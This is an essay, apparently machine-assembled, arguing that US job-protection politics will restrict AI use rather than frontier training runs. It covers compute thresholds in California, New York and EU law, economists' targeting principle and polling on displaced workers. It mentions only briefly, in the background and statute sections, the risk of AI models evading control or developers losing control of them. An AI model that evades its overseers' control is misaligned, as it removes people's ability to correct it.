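# Why job-protection politics may leave frontier AI training untouched

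## From a training run to a lost job

Job-protection politics is the effort by workers, unions and voters to get governments to protect jobs from an outside threat, such as cheap imports or a new machine. In the United States, artificial intelligence became one of those threats in 2025 and 2026. The effect of the resulting demands on AI itself is less obvious. Workers lose jobs to AI when employers use it, which can be months or years after a laboratory built it. A government could therefore restrict its use, retrain workers and support their incomes while the leading laboratories kept building more capable systems. There is a five-premise argument for expecting roughly this outcome. People who reject it expect anger over jobs to turn on the AI companies and lead to government licensing, halts on data centers or bans on advanced development.

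Some people want to slow frontier AI development for reasons unrelated to jobs. They fear that more capable models will help criminals break into computer systems or make biological weapons, or that developers will lose control of the models. They want limits on training as well as on sale and use, because thieves could steal a model, or it could do damage inside the company that built it, before any customer sees it.

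### Six stages

Suppose a company builds a new AI model that an insurer eventually uses to process claims. The company first needs specialized AI chips, most of them designed by the American company Nvidia. The AI company or its cloud provider decides how many to order. Governments can tax or subsidize chips, or control who may buy them. The United States, for instance, limits sales of its most advanced AI chips to China.

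The chips go into a data center, a warehouse of computers that needs a lot of electricity and cooling. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil 2026), a Carnegie Endowment survey of rival forecasts, reports that the largest technology companies are funding data centers that will use more power than Los Angeles. Executives and investors decide whether to build, but a local board usually has to grant permits and a utility has to supply the electricity. This gives neighbors a say that they don't have at any other step between a training run and a lost job. Chips, data centers and electricity make up what the industry calls compute. A moratorium on building or permitting new data centers would limit how fast compute grows.

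The next step is training, which here means all the computing that produces a model or makes it more capable, before or between releases. A model consists mainly of a very long list of numbers, called weights, that determine its output for a given input. In the first phase of training, software feeds the model passages of text, has it predict the next word or fragment of a word, measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. This is repeated across trillions of fragments. Later phases adjust the weights further, using chosen examples (fine-tuning) or rewarding successful attempts at a task (reinforcement learning). A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of general capability yet reached.

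The AI company's executives decide how large a training run to attempt and when to start it. A government could respond with a training limit or with a duty to report or test. A training limit forbids the run, caps its size, delays it or makes it wait for permission. A duty to report or test lets the run proceed and only requires the company to disclose what it is doing, or to check the model for dangerous abilities and hand over the results. But if the company may not continue until the model passes a test, that test is a training limit, even if lawmakers call it an evaluation in the statute.

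After training a model, the company decides whether to sell access, publish the weights for anyone to download, or keep the model for its own staff. Deployment means any use of a trained model, whether by customers or only inside the company that built it. Inference, the computing done each time someone runs the model, draws on much the same compute as training. At this stage, a government could demand information, order a model off the market, or require a license. "Licensing" can mean approval before training or approval before release. A company that fails to get a release license still has the trained model.

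Now the insurer makes its own decision, and the price is tempting. *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026), a study of firms' spending, reports that the businesses most exposed to AI replaced each dollar of labor with about three cents of AI. The paper adds that total employment need not fall, since firms may also hire people to install and maintain the systems. If an employer holds back at that price, the reason is probably not cost. Tawil mentions the need for people to check the output in law, medicine and finance, and the regulations that protect licensed professions. Governments can add to these obstacles with a use restriction, which is a rule on where, how or by whom AI may be used, such as a requirement that a human be present. They can also make each use more expensive with a token tax, charged on the units of text or data that a model processes.

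Last, the insurer lays off claims staff or does not replace those who leave. Both are displacement, meaning the loss of a job, or of hiring that would have happened, because AI does the work. Real employers have announced such plans. *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), from the Chinese financial site CFi.CN, mentions that the insurer Allstate plans to shrink its workforce as part of an AI efficiency program and that Procter & Gamble intends to cut its supply-chain staff by 20 to 30 percent by 2030 through automation.

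When employers lay workers off, a government can require notice and provide compensation, including unemployment benefits, retraining and basic income. One Senate bill would also make employers disclose whether AI was a factor in a mass layoff. It is much harder to help when an employer leaves a vacancy unfilled, because there is no dismissed worker to notify or pay, and the applicant who would have got the job has no way of knowing it. Unfilled vacancies may be more common than layoffs. The labor-policy researcher Liya Palagashvili testified at a Senate hearing in July 2026 that data on young workers in the most exposed fields fit slower hiring better than layoffs (Roll Call, *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts*, 2026).

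The harm to jobs occurs when a company uses AI, while a training limit would act several stages earlier. This gap is the channel mismatch. If a government banned new training runs, the insurer could still replace claims staff with the model it already has. A ban on AI in claims handling would protect those staff, but the laboratory could still start its next training run.

Training has some bearing on jobs. Tawil uses "the alarmed" for people who expect AI to replace a large share of white-collar labor within about a decade, among them Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Their forecast depends on models improving through more compute and better training methods. "The patient", in the same survey, think that technical limits and slow-moving organizations will spread the change over several decades. A worker who shares the alarmed view has a direct reason to want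 the next training run stopped, but stopping it would do little for a worker who has already lost a job to an existing model.

### How much displacement so far

By late 2026 AI had probably kept some young Americans from getting a first job, without any visible effect on total employment. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used payroll records covering millions of US workers through June 2026 and found no economy-wide displacement. But employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with that of their less-exposed peers, mostly because employers hired fewer of them. Researchers disagree mainly about whether AI is the cause. Iscenko and Millet, in a study described in Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market*, found that job postings in exposed occupations began falling in 2022, before the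 release of ChatGPT, and they blame rising interest rates. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap persists when they control for exposure to interest rates and when they leave out technology firms. But they concede that it narrows when they control for education and that some of the divergence predates generative AI, and they do not present the 19 percent as a causal estimate. Other data are just as mixed. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. In California, Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026), in *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)*, found no statewide surge in unemployment claims from exposed occupations, but claims did rise among college-educated workers in those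 occupations and in the San Francisco Bay Area. Employers themselves attribute more job losses to AI. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 75,321 announced job cuts in November 2026 (Blumenfeld 2026, *Challenger Report*). Employers attributed 20,992 of those to AI, and 142,393 over the first eleven months of the year, or 21 percent of all announced cuts, according to the firm's figures in CFi.CN. These figures count planned cuts and rely on employers' stated reasons, and AI is a more flattering reason to give investors than weak sales. The cuts are also small compared with ordinary turnover, since American employers lay off or dismiss well over a million people in a normal month.

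### What the compute thresholds require

Nobody can measure in advance how capable a model will be, so legislators have used the amount of computing in its training as a stand-in. California and New York both set the threshold at 10^26 arithmetic operations, including those used in fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. One chip performing 10^15 operations a second, about the speed of Nvidia's 2022 H100, would need more than three thousand years to reach that threshold, while a hundred thousand chips running at 40 percent of that speed would need about a month.

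The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets a lower threshold, 10^25 operations, above which it presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk". The company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, which can be before the training run ends. It must also test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and reduce the risks it finds. It must report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. These duties began to apply in August 2025. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines, and it can order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model from the European market. That power is strong, but it applies to selling the model, so the company would keep the model and could train another.

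California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, puts its heaviest duties on developers above the threshold that have more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to AGORA's archive copy of the statute, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these companies must publish a safety framework explaining how they decide whether a model could be catastrophic and what they do about it, as well as a transparency report with each new frontier model. They must also send the state a summary of any assessment of risks from their internal use of their models, normally every three months. That internal use would otherwise not be covered, because the statute defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger.

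The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats much of this nearly word for word, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The governor signed the final amendments in March 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

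Neither state includes job losses, however large, in the catastrophic risk it regulates. Both define that risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident in which a model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

Two provisions come closer to limiting training than the rest. Both states require a large developer to comply with its own framework, so a company that promised in its framework to stop training at some danger point would be legally required to stop. But the company could rewrite the promise, provided it published the new version and a justification within thirty days. New York also bars a large developer from developing a frontier model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement on file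 and has paid its share of the regulator's costs. This requirement is better described as registration than licensing, because the statement covers names, addresses, major owners and contact people, and the model doesn't have to pass a safety test.

No law in force in December 2026 appears to cap or forbid a training run because of its size. American chip export controls may have a similar effect on Chinese laboratories by leaving them with less compute, but they don't limit what a laboratory may do with the chips it has. The United States chose not to impose such a cap. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* describes SB 53 as a preference for transparency and disclosure over control or restrictions on capability. Congress could still go further. In September 2026 Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override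 state AI laws, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, treats a federal standard as a possibility after the November elections and expects the patchwork of American rules to last.

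## The argument in five premises

The channel mismatch alone doesn't predict what governments will do. A legislature could respond to layoffs at the insurer by stopping training runs, however roundabout that would be. To conclude that frontier training will go on much as before, one needs five premises:

1. *People lose work to AI when someone uses it.* This is nearly true by definition, so awkward cases test it better than statistics do.
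2. *Those who lose work, or fear losing it, press for remedies at that point, with tools that governments and unions already have.* Surveys of what worried people want bear on this, as do past fights over imports and machines.
3. *Such remedies leave training lawful.* Here the evidence is the wording of bills, statutes and union contracts.
4. *They do not shrink training much indirectly.* A developer that loses customers to a use restriction may have less money for its next run, or may have chips to spare for it, so the finances of AI companies matter here.
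5. *Nothing else in the same politics carries a training limit.* Data center moratoria are the most obvious threat to this premise. Licensing and bans are another, and some people who fear advanced AI hope that mass job loss would turn labor movements toward an international ban on frontier research.

Premises 1 to 3 establish only that job-protection laws would not forbid training. A laboratory might still be unable to pay for training, or it might face a ban that angry workers helped to pass but that the ban's sponsors justified on other grounds. Premises 4 and 5 rule out those possibilities. Premise 5 is the hardest to establish because a single effective moratorium would refute it. Even if all five premises hold, training could still be limited for reasons unrelated to jobs, such as fear of engineered viruses.

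### The targeting principle

Economists have long recommended correcting a harm with the policy instrument that acts most directly on it, which they call the targeting principle. The principle draws partly on the work of the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen, who in 1952 treated economic policy as a set of equations linking targets, such as levels of employment and inflation, to instruments, such as tax rates and interest rates. Most instruments affect most targets, but a government with two instruments can usually find settings that hit two targets. With one instrument, it can hit one target and has to accept whatever happens to the other. So a government that wanted both fewer layoffs and slower frontier training would generally need two instruments. If it passed only a use restriction, just strict enough to protect claims handlers, it would have to accept whatever pace of training resulted.

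Tinbergen counted instruments without assigning each one to a target. Jagdish Bhagwati and V. K. Ramaswami worked out the assignment for trade policy in the 1960s, and Econlib's *Jagdish Bhagwati* summarizes it as fixing the problem at its source. *The Generalized Theory of Distortions and Welfare* (Bhagwati 1969) then ranked the options for a government determined to keep a certain number of people working in one industry. Less direct policies rank lower because they add side effects the government has no reason to want. The best option is to subsidize the workers' employment. A subsidy for the industry's output comes second, because it pays for machines as well as workers. A tariff on competing imports comes third, because it amounts to an output subsidy plus a tax on consumers.

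By the same reasoning, a training limit is a poor way to protect the insurer's claims staff. A subsidy for hiring them affects little besides their jobs. A ban on AI in claims handling protects their jobs too, but it keeps insurance more expensive than necessary. A training limit protects the staff less than either of these policies, and it also denies the next model to people who could use it without putting anyone out of work.

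Costinot and Werning (2026), in *Should We Tax Trade?*, give the principle as a formula. For a single harmful activity at home, such as air pollution, it comes to this:

best tariff = (harm − direct tax) × (change in pollution ÷ change in imports)

The harm is the cost to society, per unit of pollution, that the polluter doesn't pay. Once a direct tax equals that harm, the first bracket is zero and so is the best tariff, however strongly imports affect pollution. Costinot and Werning call using tariffs for such purposes "acupuncture with a fork". They don't apply the formula to AI training, but it is easy to do so. The case for limiting training to protect jobs would then depend on how much harm remains after governments have done what they can at the workplace, and on how much displacement one more training run causes.

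The remaining harm could be large. Costinot and Werning concede that real governments often lack precisely targeted policies, and that a tariff may then be a flawed but practical alternative. The same problem arises with AI wherever employers leave vacancies unfilled. Their other exception is harm that originates abroad, where domestic taxes don't reach. If an American insurer lost business to a foreign rival that ran an American model, a US restriction on AI use wouldn't constrain the rival, but a limit on training the next model might.

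Even with imperfect tools, this kind of analysis yields small taxes. MIT's *Should we tax robots?* reports Costinot and Werning's estimates that the best tax on robots is 1 to 3.7 percent of their value and the best tax on trade is 0.03 to 0.11 percent. Their underlying paper, *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, also concludes that technological progress remains welcome when governments have only limited tax instruments. The figures would be different for a technology that replaced far more labor, but they might not be higher, because in their model the best tax can fall as automation and inequality increase.

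The Economic Innovation Group (EIG), in *AI: To Steer or Not To Steer*, draws a similar conclusion about AI from the history of telephone operators. When AT&T introduced mechanical switches in the 1930s, operators often lost their jobs. Years later they were less likely to be working, and those who had found new jobs were mostly in lower-paying occupations. Later cohorts of young women found other work without a significant fall in wages. EIG is glad that the government didn't stop the switches and thinks policy should reduce the harm to existing workers. That advice fits AI less well if the payroll evidence is right, because the people losing out so far are mostly young and looking for a first job.

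None of this predicts what voters and politicians will do. Tariffs come third on Bhagwati's list, yet governments impose them. Costinot and Werning quote the economist Dani Rodrik, who said that explaining tariffs as a way to help favored groups is like explaining Edmund Hillary's climb of Everest by a wish for mountain air, since there are easier ways to achieve either goal. McKitrick, an economist who applies the targeting principle to energy and environmental policy, calls the principle intuitively obvious and is surprised at how rarely governments follow it. From 1920 to 1933, the United States fought drunkenness by banning the manufacture, transport and sale of alcohol, while drinking it remained legal. A government could similarly try to protect jobs by closing training clusters.

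So premise 2 needs a political reason, and the most plausible is convenience. Unions have contracts with employers but usually not with AI laboratories. States already license lawyers and doctors and pay unemployment benefits, but few officials have supervised a training run. In *AI Policy & Labor Politics*, an essay from early 2025, Anton Leicht expected politicians to pull established blueprints "from the drawer": negotiated job guarantees, oversight requirements that hinder adoption, and bans on using AI for tasks it could automate. But Leicht also mentioned that politicians could withdraw the easy permits, energy projects and help with investment that support rapid AI progress, perhaps before job losses were widespread. These tools are also familiar, and they would affect training through the supply of compute.

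### Leicht's survey of job policies

Later in 2025, Leicht's *AI & Jobs: Politics without Policy* reviewed the remedies then on offer. Leicht judged that a mainstream politician would not feel good about introducing any of them as a bill the next day.

Universal basic income would keep people solvent without giving them meaningful work or political leverage. Once nobody needed their labor, a government could stop paying. A majority of Americans opposed the idea in 2020, and Leicht expects it to become even less popular when opponents tell voters they would be paying for other people.

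Universal basic compute, which OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman has promoted, would give everyone a share of computing capacity to use or sell. Leicht thinks such a share could give its owner more lasting leverage than a monthly payment, since it is something like productive capital. A recipient who sells the share, however, is left with what amounts to a basic income. No sizable group of voters thinks of compute as useful to them, so few would welcome it in place of a job.

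Human augmentation means using AI to help workers instead of replacing them. The weak version is a legal requirement to keep a human in the loop for important decisions. Leicht objects that this sounds like bureaucracy and would slow down a country that is competing with others. The strong version would steer the technology itself toward tools and away from agents that work independently. Leicht likes the goal, but sees money and technical progress going into agents, and fears that a country that pushed hard the other way would end up with worse AI. The strong version is the only proposal in the survey that would change what laboratories train, although Leicht has research funding and incentives in mind more than prohibitions.

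Leicht's last category, adoption barriers, covers restrictions on using AI, such as laws that bar it from certain legal tasks. Leicht grants that these would slow firms down for a time and that unions might like them. But Republicans would risk losing their new allies in the technology industry, Democrats would look like technophobes, and economies with enough barriers would eventually fall behind.

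Leicht expected politicians to stay interested even without good ideas and to adapt the ones they had, such as rules against automation like those at American ports, antitrust action to separate AI developers from the largest technology companies, or tariffs to create jobs that AI can't do. Leicht never mentions a training limit, even though the intended readers were AI policy specialists, who know the idea well. This omission gives premises 2 and 3 some support, though only as much as one analyst's list can. But the list also raises a problem for premise 2, because if the remedies closest to the workplace are as unattractive as Leicht thinks, anger over jobs may turn to other targets. Antitrust action is already aimed at AI companies rather than at the point of use.

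Proposals from 2026 have mostly focused on the workplace. Leicht and Ball (2026), in *Betting on Humans*, want to tax AI and labor equally, improve training and measurement, and temporarily subsidize junior jobs. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) survey that separates the alarmed from the patient recommends better data and pilots of applied training and wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people forced into lower-paid jobs. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* makes expanding unemployment insurance the priority if unemployment reaches 10 percent. If AI became a general substitute for human labor, Anthropic would want policymakers to consider the pace of its rollout and give firms incentives to manage displacement gradually. The company has an obvious interest in remedies that apply to its customers and not to its own training runs.

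In *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, the political economist Hall (2026) expects the public to find such offers timid once job losses are severe. Hall predicts demands for moratoria on AI in particular sectors, for worker consent to automation and for much heavier taxes. All of these could leave training lawful. But Hall also expects some form of structural intervention against the largest AI companies, and worries that politicians in a hurry would tax compute regardless of use. Such a tax would make every training run more expensive.

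### Timing and payments

Some people reach the same conclusion from timing, because they think the most dangerous models will exist before AI has put enough people out of work to change politics. Karnofsky, in *"Technological unemployment" AI vs. "most important century" AI*, points out that if AI replaced three million American truck drivers, they would find other jobs. To leave them unemployed for good, AI would have to outdo them at nearly everything, including care work and intricate manual tasks. An AI that could do the work of scientists and engineers might not need those skills, so it could come first. Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, estimates a more than 60 percent chance that AI will be able to build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028.

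A backlash may not require permanent mass unemployment, though. Hall guesses that one would start if unemployment rose by two percentage points and the public had a clear story blaming AI, while admitting the number is arbitrary. ChinaTalk's interview with Leicht, *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*, discusses why even a small amount of AI-driven unemployment could upend national politics. The five premises don't depend on any of these dates. If half of all office workers lost their jobs ten years before anyone could build a dangerous model, there would be plenty of time to limit training, but it would still be unclear whether those workers would ask for a limit.

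Others expect compensation to calm people down. The best evidence comes from Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal program for workers who lose their jobs to imports. In *The Politics of Trade Adjustment Versus Trade Protection*, Kim and Pelc found fewer calls for protection in American counties with a history of successful petitions to the program, after controlling for how hard trade had hit each county. A response from the Cato Institute called the finding surprising, arguing that the program had failed to win support for trade. Replacing lost wages may not be enough for workers displaced by AI. Even Anthropic, in a framework devoted mainly to financial support, calls such support necessary but "not sufficient", because there is dignity in work.

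The five premises could all be true even if payments calmed nobody. People could stay furious for decades, and training would continue as long as they were angry about the use of AI rather than its training. Payments matter more for premise 5, since people who feel looked after are probably harder to recruit into a campaign for a ban.

### Four awkward cases

Suppose a laboratory trains a model that could do most office work and then locks the weights away. Nobody loses a job, as premise 1 implies. The premise is harder to defend if employers hear about the model. An insurer might stop hiring claims staff because it expects to buy something similar within a year, leaving people without work because of a model no one had used. But the insurer would be responding to expected future use, and a credible ban on AI in claims handling would remove its reason to wait. The laboratory could also withhold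 the model from customers but use it in-house. That counts as deployment, so any jobs lost there would be lost to the model's use.

If all training stopped tomorrow but existing models stayed on sale, firms would go on adopting them for years. The essay *Lab vs. Life* separates inventing a model from the later work of building products, getting people to adopt them and changing organizations to suit. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* likewise describes a large gap between what AI can do and the labor it displaces, although its author suspects that AI will help to remove the obstacles. Claims handlers could therefore keep losing their jobs throughout the freeze. Displacement would slow if the freeze covered fine-tuning, which some firms need to adapt a model to their own tasks, and it would eventually level off at the limit of what existing models can do.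 So a training freeze would mainly protect the jobs of people whom today's models can't replace.

Premise 3 fails when the threatened workers are AI researchers. If a laboratory hands the design and running of its experiments to AI, as Clark's forecast implies it could within a few years, the researchers lose their jobs because their employer uses a model. Premise 1 therefore still holds, but the employer is using the model to make the next one. A rule that a human must design each experiment would restrict both use and training. It would hold the laboratory to roughly the pace that human researchers can manage, which is a modest limit now but would become a severe one if AI could do the work many times faster.

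Researchers probably won't campaign for such a rule, given what laboratories pay them, but they may not need to. Worker consent to automation is among the demands Hall predicts. If Congress gave every employee in the country a veto over automation, laboratory staff would have one too unless the companies obtained an exemption. Lawmakers could therefore limit AI training unintentionally, through a law meant to protect workers in other jobs, such as those in call centers.

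Models that keep learning from their users raise a similar difficulty. A developer can record how customers use a product and train the next version partly on those records. A use restriction then deprives the developer of some data, which is an indirect effect of the kind premise 4 covers. If the weights changed continuously as people used the model, running it and training it would be the same process. A ban on AI in claims handling would then also ban any training that took place there.

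How much this matters depends on where progress comes from. *Lab vs. Life* contrasts a scenario in which a laboratory develops superintelligence in relative isolation with the view that inventors need constant feedback from real-world use. If isolation is enough, restricting AI use in a dozen occupations could barely slow a frontier laboratory. If progress depends on users, the same restrictions might slow it considerably, even if their supporters wanted only to protect their jobs.

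### Workers who foresee the next model

The most serious objection to the argument is that the people with most to gain from a training freeze are those whose jobs existing models can't yet do. Premise 2 seems to assume that workers oppose the models they already face, but a paralegal who has watched AI take over a colleague's work can object before it is able to do her own. According to Hall, Dario Amodei has predicted that within five years AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and raise the unemployment rate to between 10 and 20 percent. Anyone who believes that, and who thinks today's models can't cause it, has a reason to oppose their successors. Stopping a handful of companies from training a model might also be easier than fighting thousands of employers over its use.

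People can fear job losses before they happen. Saunders, in *The Backlash That Hasn't Arrived...Yet*, describes a panic over displacement that goes beyond what the labor data show. *Protectionism will Slow the Deployment of AI*, a forum post, predicts that professionals and managers will respond to the threat by getting rules passed that slow both AI deployment and research on AI capabilities. In the comments, its author adds that new federal laws may be unnecessary because agencies can stretch their existing powers, as one did when it halted evictions during the pandemic. The post also lists licensed AI development among the likely measures, but the licensing it describes would favor large companies that agree to stay out of certain uses. A company with such a license could be barred from legal work and still train any model it liked.

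Workers have to foresee the threat to their jobs fairly specifically before they demand a limit on AI training. According to EIG, Theodore Maiman was still looking for uses for the laser several years after he invented it. If inventors can't predict what their inventions will do, paralegals and claims handlers may not know which of them the next model threatens, and people who don't know that they share a problem seldom organize. Once they do know, a rule about their own occupation gives them much of the protection that a training limit would, while still letting them benefit from AI elsewhere. One reply to the forum post similarly argues that lawyers might defeat an invention that harmed only lawyers, but that few groups would unite against one that benefited nearly everybody. Lawfare reports that taxi drivers in Wuhan petitioned the city to restrict Baidu's robotaxi service, in a dispute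 that spread widely on social media in mid-2024. The restriction would have protected their fares, whatever Baidu went on to develop.

This reply works best for people who have an occupation to defend. Wuhan's taxi drivers had a trade and a city government to petition. A graduate no insurer has hired has no employer to bargain with, usually has no union, and can't be sure which occupation to protect. For that graduate, a limit on AI training may be no more remote a remedy than a rule about claims handling.

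## What people worried about jobs ask of government

A graduate who can't get hired by an insurer could ask the government for an income, a training course, a public job, a rule keeping AI out of claims handling, or a halt to the next frontier AI training run. According to premise 2, people in this position mostly press for remedies at the workplace. Pollsters could test this by offering all five options in one question, but they rarely do.

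Political scientists usually sort such policies by how they affect the technology. Compensation lets the technology spread and pays the people it harms. Retraining is compensation in the broad sense, but researchers often analyze it separately because it is meant to get people back into work. Other policies slow the technology down, and some researchers call these protectionist, by analogy with tariffs. A government could slow employers' adoption of AI or slow the laboratories that develop it. Someone who tells a pollster that AI should slow down might mean either, but only a wish to slow the laboratories would count against premise 2.

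### Surveys from before ChatGPT

The clearest evidence that worried workers want to slow technology comes from Spain. In *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences*, Gallego, Kuo and colleagues (2022) surveyed 3,100 members of the Spanish workforce online in late 2018. They asked whether the government should speed up or slow down the adoption of new technology at work. Among those asked without lead-in questions, 66 percent wanted faster adoption and fewer than 5 percent wanted slower. Most people were also optimistic about their own job prospects, and only 19 percent expected technology to harm them.

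The most worried respondents, a minority, scored 28 points higher out of 100 than the least worried on support for slowing adoption, but they were no more likely to favor higher unemployment benefits or more public services. Gallego and colleagues also ran an experiment in which a random third of respondents first answered questions about technology at work. Answering those questions first raised support for slowing adoption among people whose background and politics predicted pessimism, but it had no clear effect on their support for benefits.

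So worry about jobs did create some demand for slower technology. But 28 points is just over one step on a five-step answer scale, and a worried worker may only have moved from wanting somewhat faster adoption to having no preference. The wording also favored slowing, because the questions on benefits and services mentioned higher taxes while the question on adoption mentioned no drawback. These workers wanted to slow employers' use of technology. The Spanish results are discouraging for anyone who expects compensation to satisfy worried workers, but they fit premise 2 well.

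Americans, by contrast, asked for money when researchers gave them bad news about their own jobs. In the spring of 2022, Golin and Rauh surveyed 4,284 workers and job-seekers aged 24 to 54 for *The Impact of Fear of Automation* (2022). Respondents first estimated their chance of losing a job, or failing to find one, because of automation, robots or AI within ten years. The average estimate was about 35 percent. Golin and Rauh then gave half of them a figure for this risk in their own occupation. The figure was the average guess of workers in an earlier survey, but some respondents read that it came from a study by Oxford economists.

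People whose figure was at least 50 points worse than their own guess wanted an average income tax rate 4 points higher and a basic income about twice as large. Their stated chance of joining a union rose by 9 points, but they were no more likely to plan on retraining or changing occupation. None of the questions let them ask for slower adoption, though their interest in unions suggests some wanted protection in the jobs they already had.

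Other experiments found no effect on policy preferences. The political scientist Baobao Zhang ran three in which people learned about the jobs that automation might eliminate. This did not increase support for policies to prepare workers for technological change, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *No Rage Against Machines* (2019), or for retraining in particular, according to Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019). Ladreit's *Automation and Public Policy Preferences* (2022) notes that the information corrected respondents' beliefs about the threat to American jobs but did not change their views on redistribution, trade and immigration.

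Ladreit ran a similar experiment on 2,977 Americans in August and September 2022. Everyone read about a company laying off workers, but only some were told that machines would replace them. Those who were told this were no more supportive of retraining, financial help, taxes on firms or regulation, and they were more likely to think the company was justified. They became more anxious about automation's effect on American jobs in general, but not about their own occupations.

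Magistro, Loewen and colleagues (2024), in *Attitudes toward automation and the demand for policies addressing job loss*, tested whether describing the benefits of automation changes what people think of it and which policies they want. In March 2022, they had 8,033 people in Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States read about a manufacturer that was introducing new technology. Those who read only about lost jobs and lower wages rated the fairness of the decision at 3.23 out of 5, on average. Others read in general terms that there would also be new jobs and perhaps lower prices, and they averaged 3.68. A third group saw tables with specific numbers and averaged 3.37, probably because people who read only the general description had imagined a better outcome. Of the figures in the tables, prices mattered most. The average rating was 3.52 when the product's price halved and 3.19 when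 it stayed the same. Yet all three groups gave nearly identical answers about policy. Out of eight options, including basic income, job guarantees and a tax on automation, each group liked retraining best.

### Why the experiments disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from what the researchers compared. Both of Ladreit's groups read about layoffs, so the experiment shows only that layoffs due to machines create no more demand for help than other layoffs do. That demand was already high among people who read about unexplained layoffs. Close to 75 percent of them supported retraining, and about as many supported financial assistance. Everyone in the experiment by Magistro and colleagues read about automation, so that experiment can't show what they would have wanted if they had read nothing.

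Averaging can also hide real effects. Some of Golin and Rauh's respondents received figures that were better than their own guesses and others received figures that were worse, so on average the figures were only 2.4 points worse. A simple comparison between people who received a figure and people who didn't would have missed most of the effect. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) found something similar in the United States and Germany. Scientific information about automation made people less concerned, but it moved their policy demands in opposite directions depending on their prior beliefs.

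Ladreit's explanation is that respondents neither felt personally threatened nor thought automation especially unfair. A story about somebody else's employer is less alarming than a number for one's own occupation. But that difference can't be the whole explanation, since by Ladreit's account Zhang also told people about their own chances. Fairness may matter more. Magistro and colleagues cite a British experiment by Jeffrey in which politicized language about automation and inequality made people more likely to consider the inequality unfair, which raised their support for redistribution.

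People surveyed can also choose only from the answers they are given. Worried workers chose slower adoption when Gallego and colleagues offered it, and taxes, basic income and unions when Golin and Rauh offered those. Ladreit mentions another American experiment, by Wu, in which reading about automation increased demand for restrictions that, like slower adoption, limit companies' use of new technology.

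All these researchers studied earlier automation, using mostly factory examples, and did their fieldwork before ChatGPT was released in November 2022. The low level of worry in Spain in 2018 is a poor guide to the United States in 2026, when seven in ten people expected AI to cut jobs, according to Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The link between personal worry and demands for protection at work is more likely to have lasted, but it may not be as strong for AI.

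### What Americans chose in 2026

In June 2026 a polling firm showed 1,000 American adults seven ideas about AI and asked them to check all that they would ask state or federal policymakers to adopt. Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026) gives these results:

| Option | Share choosing it |
|---|---|
| Tax AI companies and data centers and pay the revenue to all Americans as an "AI dividend" | 39.9% |
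| Free retraining for all workers "to ensure optimal and safe AI use" | 37.3% |
| Easier access to unemployment benefits, including for young workers who can't find a job | 36.3% |
| Remove tax breaks and other incentives for data centers | 35.9% |
| Tie student loan payments to whether borrowers have a job and what they earn | 24.5% |
| "Ban the use of AI. Strictly enforce these regulations." | 17.7% |
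| Take no action | 8.7% |

Respondents chose two options on average, and some of the options are hard to interpret. A person who chose the dividend may have wanted the payment, the tax or both. The retraining option was partly about learning to use AI, which is little help to someone whose job is gone. The ban is the most drastic option, but it covers only the use of AI, although a laboratory with no lawful customers might not train another model. No option was limited to stopping frontier training, so people who wanted only that may have chosen the ban or the data center option as the closest match.

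The dividend might not have come first if the list had included a job. In March 2026, pollsters for Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* asked 6,594 people which approach the government should prioritize to protect Americans from AI job losses. "Creating good-paying jobs" got 54 percent, "direct income support" got 17 percent, and 15 percent wanted no intervention. The wording favored jobs, since they would pay well and the income would cover only "basic needs". But Ramamurti's *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* reports that when Blue Rose asked 12,000 Americans to imagine a world in which robots and AI did almost all paid work, they still preferred a jobs guarantee to a basic income, though consistent Democratic voters leaned the other way. The Working Families Party, a progressive party that backs many Democrats, also chose jobs in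 its platform for the midterm elections. Mother Jones' *The Working Families Party Is Riding The Anti-AI Wave* (2026) describes a program to place people in union jobs instead of paying them a dividend.

People may prefer jobs because a check replaces only part of what they would lose. For *What is Work For?*, Jacobs (2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India, with support from Google DeepMind, where Jacobs has a post. Only 26 percent valued their work mainly for pay and benefits. A third valued it for its own sake, and the rest for company or status. Most would leave their jobs for a guaranteed income equal to their salary, but a fifth would stay even if offered 120 percent of it. People who thought AI likely to take their job would settle for slightly less. Fear may make compensation more acceptable, or pessimists may just ask for less, and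 Jacobs can't tell which.

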